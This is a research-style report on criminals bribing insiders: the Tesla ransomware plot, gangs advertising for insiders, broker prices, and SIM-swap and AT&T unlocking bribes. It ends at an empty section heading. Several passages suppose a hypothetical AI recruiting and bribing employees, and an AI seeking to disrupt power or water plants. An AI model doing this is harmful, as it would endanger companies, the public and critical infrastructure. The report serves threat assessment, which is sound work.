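In August 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian visitor, offered an employee of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada $500,000, later raised to $1 million, to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. Agents recorded the rest of the negotiations and arrested Kriuchkov as he tried to leave the country. The refusal is unusually well documented, but it is poor evidence of how many other employees would refuse, because a reported offer can lead to a prosecution while a successful bribe may never be discovered.

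### From a first message to an offer

An FBI agent described the approach in a sworn affidavit filed with the complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020). Kriuchkov and the employee, who both spoke Russian, had met in 2016. On 16 July 2020 Kriuchkov contacted the employee again, using a number he got from a mutual acquaintance, and suggested a visit. He entered the United States on a tourist visa on 28 July and drove to Nevada three days later. He then took the employee and two of the employee's associates on trips, including one to Lake Tahoe, and paid for the group's activities. He avoided being in photographs but reluctantly posed for one at sunset.

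On the evening of 3 August, after dinner and heavy drinking, Kriuchkov told the employee he worked with a group that paid employees to introduce malware into their companies' networks. He said the group would pay him $500,000 to do the same at Tesla. When the employee hesitated, Kriuchkov offered to add some of his own fee, and told him to think it over and tell nobody.

The group planned to flood Tesla's systems with junk traffic to distract the security staff while the malware copied data. It would then threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid a ransom, which Kriuchkov later put at about $4 million. *Russian man pleads guilty in Nevada to plot to extort Tesla*, an Associated Press report by Ritter, Bajak and Sonner, described a plan to "cripple" the plant with ransomware. The complaint describes data theft and extortion but no plan to stop production.

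### Two weeks of recorded haggling

Charles Finfrock, who handled the report for Tesla, described it on a podcast from the security firm Nisos, *Human Intelligence Recruitment of an Employee to Deliver Ransomware*. He said the employee told his manager, who told the site's security officer. By 7 August, four days after the offer, FBI agents were watching the employee meet the man who made it and recording them with the employee's consent.

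The $1 million figure came from that recorded meeting, where the employee, by then an FBI source, said he would need more money. When Kriuchkov asked how much, the employee named $1 million, with $50,000 in advance. Finfrock says the employee sought these terms under federal direction. Uchill's *Tesla employee rejected a $1 million bribe to install malware* gives only the higher figure, but the offer the employee had reported was $500,000.

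The gang was presumably bargaining in earnest, and its offers show that it was willing to increase its total spending. Kriuchkov said the group had promised him $500,000 as well. On 18 August he reported that it had agreed to the employee's $1 million and cut his own fee to $250,000. Doubling the employee's price therefore raised their combined cost by only a quarter.

Kriuchkov at first objected to paying an advance, saying that the group never paid insiders beforehand and asking what would stop the employee from keeping the money and doing nothing. The employee answered that the group would surely find some leverage over him. After discussing escrow, the group agreed on 19 August to an advance of roughly $10,000. Two days later Kriuchkov said that the payment would be late because his partners were busy with another project. As far as Finfrock knows, the group never paid the employee.

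Allan Liska's point that employees don't trust ransomware gangs applies only loosely to this case, because the employee's doubts were partly an act. The gang's distrust of the employee was more clearly real, and it delayed the gang by two weeks, during which the FBI collected evidence.

### Arrest, plea and sentence

After the FBI contacted him, Kriuchkov drove overnight from Reno to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Agents arrested him in Los Angeles on 22 August. He first pleaded not guilty, but on 18 March 2021 he changed his plea and admitted a single charge of conspiring to damage a protected computer on purpose. The maximum sentence was five years, but Cimpanu, in *Russian who tried to hack Tesla last summer pleads guilty*, reported that the plea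 agreement set a range of four to ten months.

On 24 May 2021, Judge Miranda Du sentenced him to ten months, nearly all of which he had already served, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*. She also ordered him to pay about $14,825 for the time the company spent on the investigation. He was to stay in custody until he left the country.

Finfrock thinks the early report kept the prison sentence short, because Tesla had lost little beyond staff time and prosecutors needed a larger loss to justify a longer term. He calls this "a little bit of a loophole", because a company that stops a plot at the first step also reduces the penalty for the person behind it.

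### What Kriuchkov admitted and what he only claimed

Kriuchkov admitted conspiring to recruit the employee, steal the company's data and extort a ransom, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The recordings support the FBI's account from 7 August onwards, although the affidavit relies on summary translations from Russian. Its account of the 3 August conversation relies on the employee's memory, which fits what Kriuchkov repeated on tape. At sentencing the judge put the bribe at $500,000 and did not mention the higher figure.

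Kriuchkov's claims about the group's earlier attacks have much less support. He told the employee that the group had successfully done this several times, always with an insider's help. The first insider had supposedly installed the malware three and a half years before and still worked for the same company. Kriuchkov also said that another victim had negotiated a $6 million ransom down to $4 million. The charge concerned only the Nevada plot, so prosecutors did not have to prove any of this, and the complaint doesn't name the other companies. Electrek's *Tesla and FBI prevented $1 million ransomware hack at Gigafactory Nevada* mentioned a $4.5 million ransom that CWT Group had reportedly paid that July, but nothing in the complaint connects that payment to Kriuchkov's claims.

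The stories would be good evidence for the volume view if they were true, because several employees would have accepted bribes and got away with it. But Kriuchkov had an obvious reason to invent them. He brought up the insider who had kept his job in order to calm the employee's fear of getting caught. Finfrock could not tell whether this was the group's first attempt or its twentieth.

Two details make it a little less likely that Kriuchkov invented his stories about other victims entirely. He also described a project that had failed because of the insider, which is an odd thing to volunteer while trying to recruit someone. And before phoning a partner, he asked the employee not to reveal that he had talked about other victims. A good liar could have staged both. The stories might have given investigators something to follow up, but they shouldn't be counted as cases of insiders accepting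 bribes.

### Why this employee said no

In the affidavit, the FBI attributes the employee's cooperation to patriotism towards the United States and a sense of obligation to the company. He asked for no payment and no help with immigration. The FBI was describing its own witness, so its account is likely to be generous, but his behaviour fits it. In the second Buffalo study, about 38 percent of students named a price below $1 million for leaking a patient's records. The Tesla employee received an apparently serious offer of half a million dollars and reported it within four days.

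Finfrock, who ran the response, gives much of the credit to training that told staff to report strange approaches. But he also says the company's luckiest break was that the employee "didn't go for the money", so he did not think training guaranteed the outcome.

The gang may have chosen badly. The employee had no technical role, and Finfrock guesses that they picked him because he already knew Kriuchkov and had physical access to the network. Nothing in the complaint suggests that he had debts or a grudge. Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace told Uchill that the people most likely to accept money are those about to lose their jobs. A recruiter who knew about planned layoffs might have found an employee willing to take the bribe.

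The employee also never refused Kriuchkov directly. He asked for time, then haggled over the price for two weeks while working with the FBI. Kriuchkov presumably thought he was about to accept. An AI recruiter would have the same problem, since some of the people who seemed to agree would be cooperating with the police and asking the same questions about payment as everyone else.

### The risk of recruiting in person

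Kriuchkov travelled on his own passport, rented a car and paid for a hotel with a credit card, so the FBI could easily follow his movements once it had a first name and a description. Charles Carmakal of the security firm FireEye told Ritter and colleagues that the group could potentially have done the job from thousands of miles away. Brett Callow of Emsisoft thought the risk was strange enough to suggest either an intelligence operation or a gamble by criminals. Prosecutors never alleged a link to the Russian government.

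His partners stayed abroad and spoke to the employee by phone. The complaint identifies some of them only by nicknames such as "Kisa" and "Pasha", and when Kriuchkov pleaded guilty prosecutors had charged none of them. An AI recruiter working remotely would be in much the same position as these partners. An employee's report might cost it a prospect and an account, but nobody could arrest it at an airport. (A person directing it could still face arrest.)

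A remote recruiter could not have drawn on an old acquaintance with the employee or a weekend together at the lake. Kriuchkov's failure doesn't show how much these helped, because nobody knows whether a stranger's message would have received even a hesitant reply. The threat of arrest mattered less to Tesla than the employee's report, which would have protected the network even if Kriuchkov had never left Moscow.

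### Why prosecutions are a poor guide to acceptance

Prosecutions for attempted bribery will tend to overrepresent employees who refused, because an accepted offer becomes a case only if someone notices the attack, traces it to the employee and tells the police. A reported offer can become a criminal case within weeks, as the offer to the Tesla employee did.

The effect can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that recruiters approach 100 employees, 30 report it, and the police build a case from half of those reports, while only one acceptance in 20 ever comes to light. If 20 employees accept, the public record will contain about 15 refusals and one acceptance. If only two accept, it will contain about 15 refusals and probably no acceptances. The acceptance rate differs tenfold, but a case picked at random from the record would be a refusal about 94 percent of the time in the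 first situation and 99 percent in the second. A single refusal therefore reveals very little about how easy a workforce is to bribe.

There is some evidence that insiders often escape identification or prosecution:

- In *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017), 31 percent of organisations could not identify the person behind an incident, and a quarter lacked enough information for legal action.
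- Proofpoint, a security company, cites a survey of more than 500 executives in which 75 percent said they handled insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police.
- Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *Foreign Bribery*, estimated that American-listed companies bribing foreign officials had a 6.4 percent chance of getting caught in any given year.

None of these figures measures how often bribed employees go undetected. The two surveys cover all insider incidents, not just bribery. Karpoff and colleagues studied firms that bribe officials to win business, and derived the detection rate from a model. At that rate, a firm that paid bribes for five years would have about a 72 percent chance of escaping detection. But an employee who installs malware once may leave more or fewer traces than bribes leave in a company's accounts.

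Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, criticised a study of insider attacks for overlooking that it could include only attacks that someone had noticed, and pointed out that disruption is far more noticeable than theft. Sabotage at a waterworks would be hard to miss, but the bribe behind it might go unnoticed. Kriuchkov's group offered to deliver the malware by email, and Finfrock recalls Kriuchkov explaining that it would look as if the employee had clicked on it by accident.

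Databases of convicted insiders have the opposite bias. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, a US court had found the insider guilty in every case in the Software Engineering Institute's collection, which then held about 700. The Tesla employee committed no crime, so he could not appear in it. Many refusals are missing from court records too. Some employees tell nobody, as the MITRE test found, and when an employee does report a ransomware group's advertisement for insiders, the police may have no one to arrest because the group is abroad. This could partly explain the shortage of indictments that puzzled Jon DiMaggio.

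Experts disagree about how much the case shows about other ransomware attacks. Finfrock says he would be surprised if insiders were not helping in the vast majority of them, though he admits that his experience biases him. Katie Nickels of the security company Red Canary told Uchill that it is "very easy to overweight" one flashy incident, and that attackers did not need to approach an employee in person to install malware. Her point makes Finfrock's estimate look too high, since a gang that can get in without paying an insider has little reason to share $1 million. Finfrock advises investigators to check whether an employee who clicked on a malicious link really did so by mistake, which would help settle the question.

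### Extortion at a battery factory

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the plot "a serious attack" (Pressman, *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions*, 2020). The factory makes batteries for electric cars and energy storage. It is a large industrial site but not a public utility, so a stoppage would not have cut off anyone's power or water.

The gang wanted a ransom, which limited the bribe it could sensibly offer. Kriuchkov expected Tesla to pay $4 million, so the employee's $1 million would have been a quarter of the ransom. A hostile state trying to cause a blackout would not have this limit, but it would be asking an insider to do something worse than data theft. An employee who wouldn't help steal company files for $500,000 would probably not endanger the public for the same money.

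The employee had an ordinary job, which is more awkward for utilities. Kriuchkov's group needed only someone who could open an attachment or plug in a drive, not an engineer or an administrator. Employers that reserve their strictest vetting for the most sensitive positions would probably not apply it to someone in that role. Whether such a person could do much damage at a waterworks would depend on how well the operator had separated the office network from the control system.

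## Ransomware groups and brokers that advertise for insiders

Kriuchkov's group sent him to Nevada to recruit one employee. About a year later, other ransomware criminals were openly asking for insiders in mass emails, in ransom notes and on Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels. By 2026, researchers were describing a market with brokers, referral fees and price lists. Nearly all of this market serves fraud, theft and extortion, and very few of the advertisements are aimed at people who run power stations or waterworks.

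### Open recruitment from 2021

On 12 August 2021, the email security company Abnormal Security blocked messages asking its customers' employees to install DemonWare ransomware at work. The sender offered $1 million in bitcoin, or 40 percent of an expected $2.5 million ransom. *Nigerian Ransomware* (Hassold, 2021) describes how Abnormal Security replied as a fictitious employee and kept the sender talking for five days. The sender soon lowered the expected ransom to $250,000, and then to $120,000 when the "employee" said their company had annual revenue of $50 million. At 40 percent, the employee's share would have been $48,000.

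The sender was a man in Nigeria who said he was trying to build a social network. He had collected the names of senior executives from LinkedIn and sent them phishing emails to steal their passwords, and he turned to bribery only when that failed. He claimed to have written the ransomware himself, but its code was free to download. His campaign shows that soliciting insiders takes little skill or money. Hassold reports no real employee's answer, and Abnormal's filter stopped the messages it caught, so we can't tell from this campaign how executives respond. Mass mailings like this one could account for some of the approaches executives reported to Hitachi ID that autumn.

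LockBit 2.0, a ransomware service that appeared in June 2021, advertised for insiders in its ransom note. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the software replaced the wallpaper on infected computers with a note that promised "millions of dollars" to insiders who helped the gang get into a corporate network. Most people who saw the note would have been using computers that LockBit had already locked, so the gang was presumably hoping to reach people with logins to other networks, such as outside contractors. WaterISAC's *LockBit Ransomware Recruiting Insiders to Breach Corporate Networks* (2021) alerted American water utilities to the offer on 5 August. WaterISAC circulates security warnings to the whole sector, so its notice is not evidence that LockBit was targeting water utilities in particular.

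LAPSUS$, a loose group of hackers based mainly in Britain and Brazil, recruited more selectively. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, traces the group's recruiting back to at least November 2021, when a core member used Reddit to offer employees of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week. On 10 March 2022 the group advertised on Telegram for employees of telecom, software, gaming, call-centre and server-hosting companies. Rapid7's *Cybercriminals' Recruiting Effort Highlights Need for Proper User Access Controls* (2022) treats the Telegram appeal as a departure from the group's earlier phishing, but the group had already tried to recruit insiders on Reddit four months before.

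Phone company staff were valuable because they could carry out a SIM swap, which moves a victim's number to a SIM card the attacker holds and diverts calls and login codes. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US government panel that consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals about LAPSUS$ and similar groups, also reports that LAPSUS$ offered the same $20,000 a week for SIM swaps, but not what the group paid. In one case LAPSUS$ targeted an American phone company and tried to take over numbers belonging to FBI and Defense Department personnel. Extra protections on those accounts stopped the attempt, which slightly supports the barrier view.

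LAPSUS$'s Telegram channel had more than 45,000 subscribers, and defenders could also read it. Microsoft was already investigating a compromised account when the group boasted on the channel about stealing Microsoft's source code, and the boast prompted the company to step in sooner and interrupt the theft (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft also found that LAPSUS$ had got into some organisations by recruiting employees of those organisations or their suppliers, but did not say how many or whether any of the recruits had answered an advertisement.

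### Medusa's offer to a BBC reporter

In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, gives a rare first-hand account of a solicitation. In July 2025 a stranger calling himself Syn contacted him on the messaging app Signal. Syn said he recruited for Medusa, a ransomware service that US authorities said had hacked more than 300 victims. He offered 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to Tidy's work computer. Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along.

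Syn then raised the offer to 25 percent of a ransom that he expected to reach tens of millions. When Tidy asked how he could trust the gang, Syn promised a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, about $55,000 at the time. That was several times the advance that Kriuchkov's group had agreed to and never paid. Tidy didn't go far enough to find out whether Medusa would have paid the deposit.

Later accounts differ slightly from Tidy's own. The British security company NCC Group (2026) writes that Medusa raised its offer after the first approach failed, and Computer Weekly's *Ransomware gangs focus on winning hearts and minds* reports that Tidy had rebuffed it. Tidy's account is that he had said he was potentially interested. The increase therefore shows what the gang would promise someone who seemed willing, but not whether more money can overcome a refusal.

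After three days Tidy decided to ask the BBC's information security team for advice, but it was a Sunday, so he stalled, planning to speak to his colleagues the next morning. Syn lost patience. Tidy's phone began receiving requests to confirm a login to his BBC account, about one a minute. Attackers send these floods of requests hoping the victim will approve one by mistake or to make them stop. Tidy called the security team, which cut him off from every BBC system as a precaution. That evening Syn apologised, said his team had been testing the login page, and insisted the deal was still open. Tidy didn't reply, and a few days later Syn deleted his account.

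An employee who doesn't accept a bribe can still be useful to the recruiter. Syn asked Tidy about the BBC's network and sent him computer code to run on his laptop. When the bribe stalled, the gang tried to get the same access by wearing him down with repeated login prompts. Telling the security team earlier would have reduced this risk, but even Tidy, who reports on cybercrime, didn't call them until the prompts began.

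Syn told Tidy that a surprising number of employees would provide access, and named a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider where he said insiders had done so. Kriuchkov had made similar claims, and Syn's are no better supported, since Tidy reports no confirmation from either company. Syn also seems to have known little about Tidy. He assumed that Tidy had high-level access to BBC systems, and Tidy is still not sure whether Syn realised he was talking to a journalist.

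### Brokers, deposits and prices

Pogorelec (2026), in *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll*, describes a study by Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums. Some criminals pay brokers to find a suitable employee, or pay a referral fee to anyone who suggests one. Others look for planted insiders, people willing to apply for a job at the target company and misuse it once hired. The employee may earn a fee for each action, a share of the proceeds or a regular income.

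Neither side can sue the other, so in some deals a third party holds the buyer's money in escrow until the insider delivers. In others, the buyer pays in stages. These arrangements address the kind of distrust that delayed Kriuchkov's group for two weeks.

TrendAI found that the most valuable insiders can approve a transaction, restore an account or override a fraud check, which an outsider with a stolen password often cannot do convincingly. ITPro's *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'* gives some prices from the TrendAI study: $1,000 to $7,000 for lifting a ban on a social media account, and $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information. Researchers at the security company Check Point found payouts of $3,000 to $15,000 for one-off access or particular files, according to Hackread's *Insiders Offered Cash by Cybercriminals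 to Bypass Company Security*. In 2021 the ransomware gang BlackMatter offered $3,000 to $100,000 for access to a large company's network, whether or not the seller worked there (advertisement reproduced in Krebs on Security, 2021).

These prices are far below the millions that LockBit and Medusa talked about. Buyers have to pay a fixed fee even if the scheme fails, but they pay a share of a ransom only if the victim pays, so the smaller fees are probably a better guide to what insiders earn. Few students in the Buffalo studies named prices that low.

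Matt Hull of NCC Group thinks well-resourced gangs such as Medusa can afford to attract insiders and smaller ones often can't. This is plausible when the gang has to pay a deposit or a fixed fee, but the DemonWare sender promised $1 million with no sign of having it. An AI recruiter without funds could make the same kind of promise, though it would have more trouble with an employee who, like Tidy, asked for a deposit.

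### Counting the advertisements

Three companies that watch criminal forums have published counts, and the totals differ by a factor of about 500. Intel 471's most recent figures are in Pogorelec's article, and its 2025 figures are in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*. BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* reports NordStellar's count, and TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* reports Flashpoint's.

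| Company | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NordStellar | 12 months | Unique dark-web posts seeking insiders | 25 |
| Intel 471 | 2025 | Insider-related posts | 41, of which 19 sought an insider |
| Intel 471 | Published October 2026 | Records of recruitment, insider claims and services | 85, of which 45 were recruitment |
| Flashpoint | July 2025 to July 2026 | Insider-threat posts | 12,653, about 75% from insiders selling access |

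TechRadar dates all 12,653 posts to July 2026, but it also gives a rate of about 34 a day, which would take about a year to reach that total. Much of the gap between Flashpoint's and NordStellar's counts probably comes from what each included. NordStellar left out repeats and posts by people offering to sell. If Flashpoint counted repeats, one seller who posted the same offer in ten channels every day would add 3,650 posts a year.

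Intel 471's two studies sorted their material differently, so the rise from 41 to 85 doesn't show that the trade doubled. In 2025, 14 of the 41 posts came from people who claimed to have an insider and two from people who claimed to be one. The later sample had 15 claims of insider capability, 12 advertisements for services and a few other items, including a recruitment guide and a complaint. Intel 471 notes that much of the recruiting moves to private channels, so its counts probably understate the total.

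In the 2026 sample, 19 leads involved transport, 17 technology and 15 telecom. Another 26 covered several sectors or fitted none clearly. Some leads named more than one industry, and Pogorelec warns that the figures do not measure how common insider threats are in each. The buyers in transport wanted people who could find, hold or reroute shipments and change the records. TrendAI says this access is attractive because a false "delivered" scan can release payment for goods that never arrived. Transport's top ranking could mislead readers concerned about railways or ports, because these schemes do not require anyone who can operate a signal or a crane.

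### Why an advertisement isn't an acceptance

Recruitment posts show that someone wanted an insider, but no number of them can give an acceptance rate, because they don't show how many employees saw the offer, replied or went through with it. Counting replies wouldn't give the rate either, since some come from people like Hassold and Tidy who have no intention of helping. An advertisement may run for months because the recruiter is hiring steadily or because the recruiter has never found anyone.

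Offers from sellers seem to be better evidence for the volume view, though a swindler can easily pose as an employee, take a deposit and disappear. If three quarters of Flashpoint's posts really came from insiders, employees would be approaching criminals more often than criminals approach them. One advertiser in Intel 471's 2025 data said he had recruited an insider at a US organisation, but again there is only his word for it.

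Established services are better evidence. TrendAI found SIM swaps, account recoveries and fraudulent refunds on sale at fixed prices, with expected turnaround times and reseller programmes. Sellers who never delivered would struggle to stay in business on forums where reputation matters. Some sellers may trick staff instead of paying them, but confirmed bribes of telecom, payment and support workers show that at least some of the supply of corrupt insiders is real. Criminals can therefore find willing insiders for these jobs, though perhaps only after asking many people.

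The companies publishing this research also sell protection against the threat. Nisos' *The Insider Threat Digital Recruitment Marketplace* (2025) is labelled "Marketing Research" and advertises the company's services beside its findings. It reports a rapid increase in insider activity from 2019 to 2024 without counting the posts, and supports this partly with the growth in Nisos' own investigations, which might just mean that Nisos won more customers. The statistics it takes from other sources are also inconsistent. It says that 83 percent of organisations reported an insider attack in the past year, five times as many as in 2023, which implies about 17 percent in 2023, but it also says that the share rose from 66 percent in 2019 to 76 percent in 2024.

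NCC Group's headline for its findings linked insider recruitment to a surge in ransomware. The surge was a 13 percent monthly rise in attacks of every kind, and the main example of recruitment was Tidy, who didn't help the gang. Intel 471's *Recruit, Dupe and Coerce* likewise promotes a monitoring platform alongside its research. But the company's figures are less alarming than its marketing. It found only 41 posts in 2025 and thinks careless employees probably put cloud services at more risk than corrupt ones do. Commercial interest seems to affect the headlines and the choice of examples more than the counts.

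### Why so few advertisements seek plant workers

TrendAI published its two-year study of the insider market in August 2026. In industry and energy, apparently the least targeted sector, criminals mostly wanted petrol station and shop staff who could give them unsupervised access to a payment terminal to fit a device that steals card details. Government insiders were the scarcest, appearing only occasionally and at premium prices. TrendAI suggests this may be because buyers doubt that the sellers are genuine, because few buyers want government insiders, or because the recruiting happens in private. Any of these reasons could also apply to plant operators.

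Lack of profit is the simplest explanation. A SIM swap can empty a cryptocurrency account within hours, but closing a valve earns nothing unless the owner pays to have the trouble stop. Yet criminals do try to extort industrial firms. TrendAI's *Mapping the Criminal Economy Targeting Critical Infrastructure* counted 3,178 listings of industrial, energy and manufacturing victims on ransomware gangs' websites between January 2024 and June 2026, 78 percent of them manufacturers. So the sector is profitable enough to attack, but the gangs don't seem to need insiders to do it.

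Ransomware groups have little reason to offer an engineer thousands of dollars and risk being reported to the police when they can buy a login for far less. Brokers sell remote access to factories and utilities on the same kinds of forum, and one offered access to a Thai manufacturer's production system for $25. The usual entry points are remote-access gateways with weak or stolen passwords.

Private recruitment is also plausible. TrendAI found that access to energy companies and utilities came up less often than access to manufacturers, cost more and changed hands more discreetly. Anyone bribing a grid operator would probably be even more careful than these sellers of stolen logins, so the recruitment wouldn't appear in public posts.

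TrendAI found little recruiting of plant workers, which fits weak or hidden demand better than a shortage of willing insiders. If refusals were the main cause, researchers might expect to find plenty of buyers asking for plant workers and nobody answering. The evidence isn't decisive, because criminals may have tried, failed and given up before the study began, or assumed that plant workers would say no.

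TrendAI describes pro-Russian and pro-Iranian hacking groups that target water and energy systems for political reasons rather than profit, and some attackers with little skill have caused physical damage. They got in mainly through control systems left exposed to the internet, so a cheaper method than bribery has been enough for them too.

It would be much less useful against a facility that had switched to manual fallback. An AI that wanted to disrupt such a plant would need people whom criminals have rarely advertised for, and the payments made to phone company clerks and parcel handlers are a poor guide to what those people would accept.

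## Bribes that worked: telecom, payment and support staff

Outsiders have repeatedly bribed phone company workers, customer support agents and at least one software developer, and court and company records often give the price. Muhammad Fahd, who lived in Pakistan, paid three AT&T workers $922,000 in a scheme that unlocked nearly two million phones. Criminals have offered phone shop employees $1,000 or more to move a customer's number to another phone. Police in Brazil say thieves paid a junior developer about $2,700 for help that let them steal more than $100 million. These cases show that some insiders will sell access to a stranger. It is much less certain that a plant operator would, because these employees mostly sold passwords or performed routine tasks, and none of them had to damage a machine or endanger a colleague.

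### The AT&T unlocking scheme

AT&T used to sell phones at a discount or in instalments, and locked each phone to its network so that customers couldn't easily leave without paying. Support staff could remove the lock for customers who met certain conditions. Customers with an unlocked phone could stop paying AT&T and buy cheaper service elsewhere, which created a market for illicit unlocking. The workers in this case used an ordinary in-house application called Torch, according to a report by the technology news site eWeek on a lawsuit that AT&T later brought.

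In June or July 2012 Fahd, using the name Frank Zhang, wrote on Facebook to an employee of an AT&T call centre in Bothell, Washington. He offered the employee a lot of money to unlock phones secretly and asked him to recruit colleagues, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. Fahd also paid some early recruits to identify other workers who might take a bribe, according to the indictment, which prosecutors summarised in the department's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019). He sent the workers batches of phone identification numbers, they unlocked the phones, and he sold the service online.

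FOX 13 Seattle's *Man sentenced to 12 years in $200 million phone-fraud scheme* (2021) reports that the three workers received $922,000 between 2012 and 2017. The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* (2021) puts the total above $1 million, which may include payments to other people. According to the indictment, one recruit got $428,500 over five years, or about $86,000 a year, which was probably more than the job paid. The $922,000 works out to about 49 cents for each phone in the scheme, while AT&T lost about $106 per phone. Although the bribes were tiny for Fahd's purposes, they were large for the workers, so the case doesn't show that a small sum can keep someone cooperating for years.

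In the spring of 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made the work harder, and some of the recruits left or lost their jobs. Fahd's remaining contacts described AT&T's systems and unlocking procedures, and installed a program that captured technical details and other employees' logins. A software developer he hired used this to write malware that let Fahd unlock phones himself from Pakistan. According to the indictment, as quoted by SecurityWeek, insiders tested several versions before planting the finished one. The new system had stopped the original method, as the barrier view would predict, but Fahd still had insiders who could explain how it worked.

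Accounts differ on who planted the software. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes it to recruits who stayed on after AT&T had dismissed others, while The Record writes that Fahd bribed another employee to do it. The difference matters for judging how far a recruit will go, because workers who had already unlocked phones for months might have come to accept planting malware gradually, but a new recruit would have agreed to it from the start.

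AT&T's engineers noticed an unusually large number of unlocks coming from Bothell. The company investigated in 2015, and fired and sued the workers it held responsible. Fahd carried on after AT&T discovered the early scheme and dismissed two of his recruits. The Hong Kong authorities arrested him in February 2018, he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in 2020, and Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced him to 12 years in prison in September 2021. AT&T calculated that the scheme unlocked 1,900,033 phones and cost the company $201,497,430.94 in unpaid instalments. Some of those customers might have stopped paying anyway, but the figure also leaves out lost service contracts. Marc Sapatin, Fahd's main contact at the company, got 18 months, and two workers with smaller roles got probation.

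Prosecutors did not announce how many AT&T workers ignored or turned down Fahd, who used the name Frank Zhang, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate from the case. But the case does cast doubt on the assumption that employees decide independently. Once Fahd had recruited one employee by messaging him from abroad, that employee could sound out colleagues he already knew. Willing employees may therefore be clustered in groups of friends, which would weaken a two-person rule if both people on a shift belonged to the same group.

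### How a SIM swap defeats a login code

Many banks, email providers and cryptocurrency exchanges text a code to a customer's phone to check that the right person is logging in. The code goes to whichever SIM card the carrier's records link to the customer's phone number. Carriers routinely change this link for customers who lose a phone or buy a new one.

After a SIM swap, the victim's number is linked to the attacker's SIM card, so the attacker receives the victim's login codes and password-reset messages. The victim's phone stops receiving messages sent to that number, including warnings about strange logins. An FBI agent described this sequence in the complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jonathan Katz* (2021), and noted that one way to arrange a swap is with the help of an insider at the carrier.

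### What carrier staff charged

Katz managed a phone company's shop in New Jersey. Around 10 May 2021, someone contacted him and then offered him $1,000 per SIM swap. He made the first swap the next day and had made five by 19 May. The buyer paid in bitcoin, and the FBI found the payments in an exchange account linked to Katz's photograph, Social Security number and driver's licence. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Telecommunications Company Manager Admits Role in SIM Swapping Scheme* (2024).

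Stephen Defiore, a sales representative at another phone company, charged even less. Over three weeks in autumn 2018, he took twelve payments totalling about $2,325, typically around $500 a day. The scheme targeted at least 19 people, so he received roughly $120 per target. A judge sentenced him to three months' probation, a year of home confinement and 100 hours of community service, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Phone Company Employee Sentenced to Three Months Probation* (2021). He also had to pay $77,417.50 in restitution, about 33 times what he was paid.

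A third case ended in September 2026, when a judge sentenced Kenneth Carter, a former employee of an AT&T shop in Portland, Oregon, to 16 months in prison. Between May 2018 and November 2019, he and his partners received $1,000 to $2,000 per SIM swap. Daily Tidings' *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps Drain Nearly $600,000* (2026) gives nearly $600,000 as the amount stolen, but later describes it as the intended loss from three victims. The judge ordered Carter to repay $99,528, the amount stolen from one of them. The sentence came nearly seven years after federal agents searched his home, so colleagues offered the same bribe in the meantime would not have seen him punished.

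Allan Liska attributed refusals to the penalty for getting caught, which far outweighs the bribe. That didn't deter Defiore, although the penalty far outweighed his bribe too. He may have thought he wouldn't get caught, or may not have thought about it much.

Commsrisk, a site that covers risk in the telecom business, argues that bribing phone company insiders is easier than hacking. Attackers choose victims they believe to be rich, often in cryptocurrency, because, as Commsrisk points out, no criminal would pay $1,000 just to see whether a random customer has more than $100 in the bank. One group in Orlando stole more than $509,475 with the help of a manager at a wireless company's office, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

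Some gangs may manage without an insider. In February 2026 a Texas court sentenced Kimionte Bennett to 70 months in prison for coordinating SIM swaps that cost victims about $1.77 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Waxahachie Man Sentenced to 70 Months in Federal Prison* mentions no carrier employee.

American regulators have written rules against SIM swapping, but carriers don't have to follow them yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published an order in the Federal Register (2023) whose protections include customer notifications. In July 2024 it postponed compliance with the whole order until the White House budget office had reviewed the paperwork involved, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). In June 2026, the rule on SIM changes still had no compliance date in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR, *Privacy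 of Customer Information*, 2026). The rule would require carriers to confirm a customer's identity by secure methods before a swap, train staff to recognise fraudulent requests, and keep employees who deal with customers out of an account until the customer has proved who they are.

Most of these measures would do more to stop a caller who tricks a clerk than a clerk who has taken a bribe. Defiore's partner sent him a four-digit PIN with each phone number, so he may well have been able to pass a PIN check. The Orlando manager used his access to bypass the company's security procedures. Requiring a second employee to approve each swap would address bribery more directly, though it would also delay legitimate customers who need to replace a broken phone.

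### Coinbase's support agents

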